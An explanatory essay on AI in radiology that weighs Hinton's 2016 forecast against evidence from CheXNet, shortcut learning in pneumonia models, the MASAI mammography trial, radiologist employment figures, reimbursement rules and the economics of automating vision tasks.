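In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three authors, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though the podcast Data Skeptic also quotes him as saying it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

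Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about how well machines would interpret images. The advice also assumed that hospitals could use the machines in place of doctors, and that radiologists did little besides interpreting images.

A year later, the prediction seemed to be coming true early. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that a 121-layer convolutional network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average radiologist. They had trained it first on ImageNet and then on most of a set of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program had labelled these X-rays by searching the radiologists' reports for 14 diseases.

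For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience each labelled 420 X-rays. The team had no definitive diagnoses to compare them with, so it scored each reader, human or machine, on agreement with the other four:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of one reader's pneumonia diagnoses that a second reader also made, and recall is the share of the second reader's diagnoses that the first also made. If one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia on 50 X-rays, a second does so on 60, and 20 of those X-rays are the same, precision is 40%, recall is 33% and F1 is 0.36.

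CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, though one of the four scored 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the lead is unlikely to be chance but could be tiny. The low scores mean the radiologists often disagreed. CheXNet's diagnoses were closer to the other readers' than a typical radiologist's were, but that doesn't prove CheXNet was correct more often. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view of the chest. Doctors need the side view for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses.

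### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the same kind of network on scans from different hospitals. Their data were the NIH collection, 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

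| Source of training scans | AUC on new scans from the same source | AUC on scans from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The networks did clearly worse on outside scans in three of the five comparisons. The other two comparisons involved Indiana, where only 39 scans showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

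The network trained on both sources had by far the highest AUC, 0.931, on the pooled scans, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans when they were tested separately. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai data. There, 34.2% of the scans had the label, partly because the labelling program counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. At NIH the share was 1.2%. In the pooled data, more than nine tenths of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four fifths of the other scans came from NIH, so a network could do well by identifying where each scan came from. Ranking scans only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

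Neural networks can easily identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Zech's team trained one to do only that, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

To find out whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the team built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new scans from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The score at the original hospitals rose because the hospital had become a better clue to whether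 a patient had pneumonia, but that clue was useless elsewhere. This is shortcut learning, as when a network recognises a cow by the grass around it.

Shortcuts can also exist within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two groups of images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner to help predict pneumonia, and testing it on new patients from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the problem.

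### Breast screening with AI

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes earlier programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In trials, radiologists did better with these programs than without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used them for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

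Radiologists may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well doctors will do with its help, which is why randomised trials matter so much in this field.

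The best evidence of a real benefit comes from the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

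| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9 to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was practically the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

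Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's organisers had decided in advance to accept AI if it raised the rate of these cancers by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore met the criterion, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

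Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Many of the other 65 or so were probably caught early by AI and would have been found in a later round of ordinary screening. Some may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, favours early detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give better evidence, especially on deaths.

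How much work AI saves also depends on local practice. Radiologists in the AI group did about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop.

Larger studies without random assignment have also found more cancers with AI, including two cited by the expert panel that found 17% and 18% more. In Germany, *PRAIM Studie* covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had AI-supported screening. Such studies show how AI performs in everyday use, but differences between the groups could explain part of any gain. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI joined two radiologists as a third reader and could send suspicious mammograms to their joint review. This also improved screening, but it didn't replace either radiologist's reading.

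Newer software has brought uneven gains. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the Transpara version used in MASAI with a later one. With the later version, the share of screen-detected cancers that did not get the highest risk score fell from 12.9% to 6.5%, but the share of interval cancers that got the highest score stayed at about 45%. The later version and three other systems all had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928, which may mean that AI working alone is near its limit. Language models' scores were similarly close together for a time after GPT-4, but there is more reason to expect a limit in mammography because some interval cancers aren't yet visible at screening.

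### What happened to radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's forecast, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Minnesota grew by 55%, to 400. Mousa adds that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

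Hinton's advice was clearly wrong. Specialist training takes five or six years, so closing the programmes in 2016 would have reduced the supply of new radiologists just as hospitals ran short of them. His prediction about image analysis was more accurate. Knowable Magazine calls it correct, which is fair for many single findings but not for everything a radiologist looks for. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed of change.

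The job figures don't rule out that AI saves labour, because demand was rising anyway as Americans grew older and more of them had health insurance. Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Faster work can also create demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, and the use of imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

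### Limits of the models

Most radiology AI tools detect one finding in one kind of scan, such as nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover part of a day's work. The FDA has cleared more than 700, but about 60% are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

Another weakness is that some models are tested at only one hospital. Mousa reports that this was true of 38% of the 2024 models whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, and that accuracy can fall by up to 20 points at other hospitals. One radiologist told her about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

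CheXNet co-author Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down by making them sort the true findings from the false ones. Software maintainers similarly have to spend time reviewing patches that have passed their tests.

Developers could reduce all of these problems with broader models and scans from more hospitals.

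### Limits of the setting

Even a perfect model's use would still be limited by payment rules and insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. They fear that one faulty program could harm many patients, so they might eventually change their terms if they see evidence that the software is more reliable.

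IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, can make a diagnosis without a doctor, but only under strict conditions. Clinics can use it only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject poor photographs. Its maker agrees to pay damages for wrong results if the clinic follows the rules.

Payment also affects which tools hospitals buy. According to a market report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), reimbursement determines which imaging AI becomes widespread. The old mammogram software, for example, spread although it didn't help. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. The number of hospitals using a tool is therefore a poor guide to how good it is.

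Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans and teach. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Their other duties can't explain the growth in jobs by themselves. If AI took over all image interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 36% fewer hours from radiologists, and the other work would have to grow by 56% to make up the difference. Radiologists also differ widely in how they divide their time. Some use imaging to guide treatment, but Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of radiologists did no such work in 2023, up from a third in 2008.

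Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, arguing that replacing them would move the risk to patients. The MASAI trial can't resolve the disagreement, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### The cost of adapting a vision system

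Outside medicine, people still do many vision tasks for the simpler reason that automating them costs too much. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated whether American firms would save money by automating 414 tasks that depend on vision. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, then compared the cost of building and running it for five years with the cost of the labour it would replace. The work worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for these tasks.

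The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but engineering a custom system would cost $1.765 million upfront and $243,000 a year to maintain. At the study's discount rate of 5%, the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even, excluding data and computing costs. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, calls this cost of adapting a general system to a particular job the "last mile".

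If one system could do each task for the whole country, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because firms guard their data and similar tasks can need different systems. For example, a program that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find cancer on ultrasound.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model firms that can automate part of a task. They put the share worth automating at 10.8% for firms acting alone and 99.6% for a system shared across the economy. The two studies use different models, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% isn't a trend. They also show why the last part of a task is expensive to automate. On a simple two-category task, a small system replaces 80% of the labour. Using four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger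 raises this only to 91%.

Cheaper general models have probably made more tasks worth automating since 2024. The original estimate assumed that firms would start from a general model, but that most would have to pay for further training. In a scenario with free data and computing and only a small engineering team, the share of tasks worth automating rose to 49%, and the bakery would break even with about 55 bakers. A multimodal model that a firm can rent and instruct in plain language comes closer to this scenario, and its developer can spread the development cost over many customers. But someone still has to connect the model to cameras and check its output. Models that identify objects well often miscount them, and they may fail to recognize a manufacturer's own parts.

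Cost is less of an obstacle in hospitals because radiologists are paid so much. A radiologist earns $571,000 a year and spends 36% of working time interpreting images, so that work costs about $206,000 a year per radiologist. Even at the full engineering cost in the 2024 study, a system that took over all of this work would pay for itself within five years at a hospital with about three radiologists, not counting the costs of data, computing and regulatory approval. Today's narrow tools can't take over all of it, and a hospital that needed a separate system for each finding would pay the engineering cost many times over.
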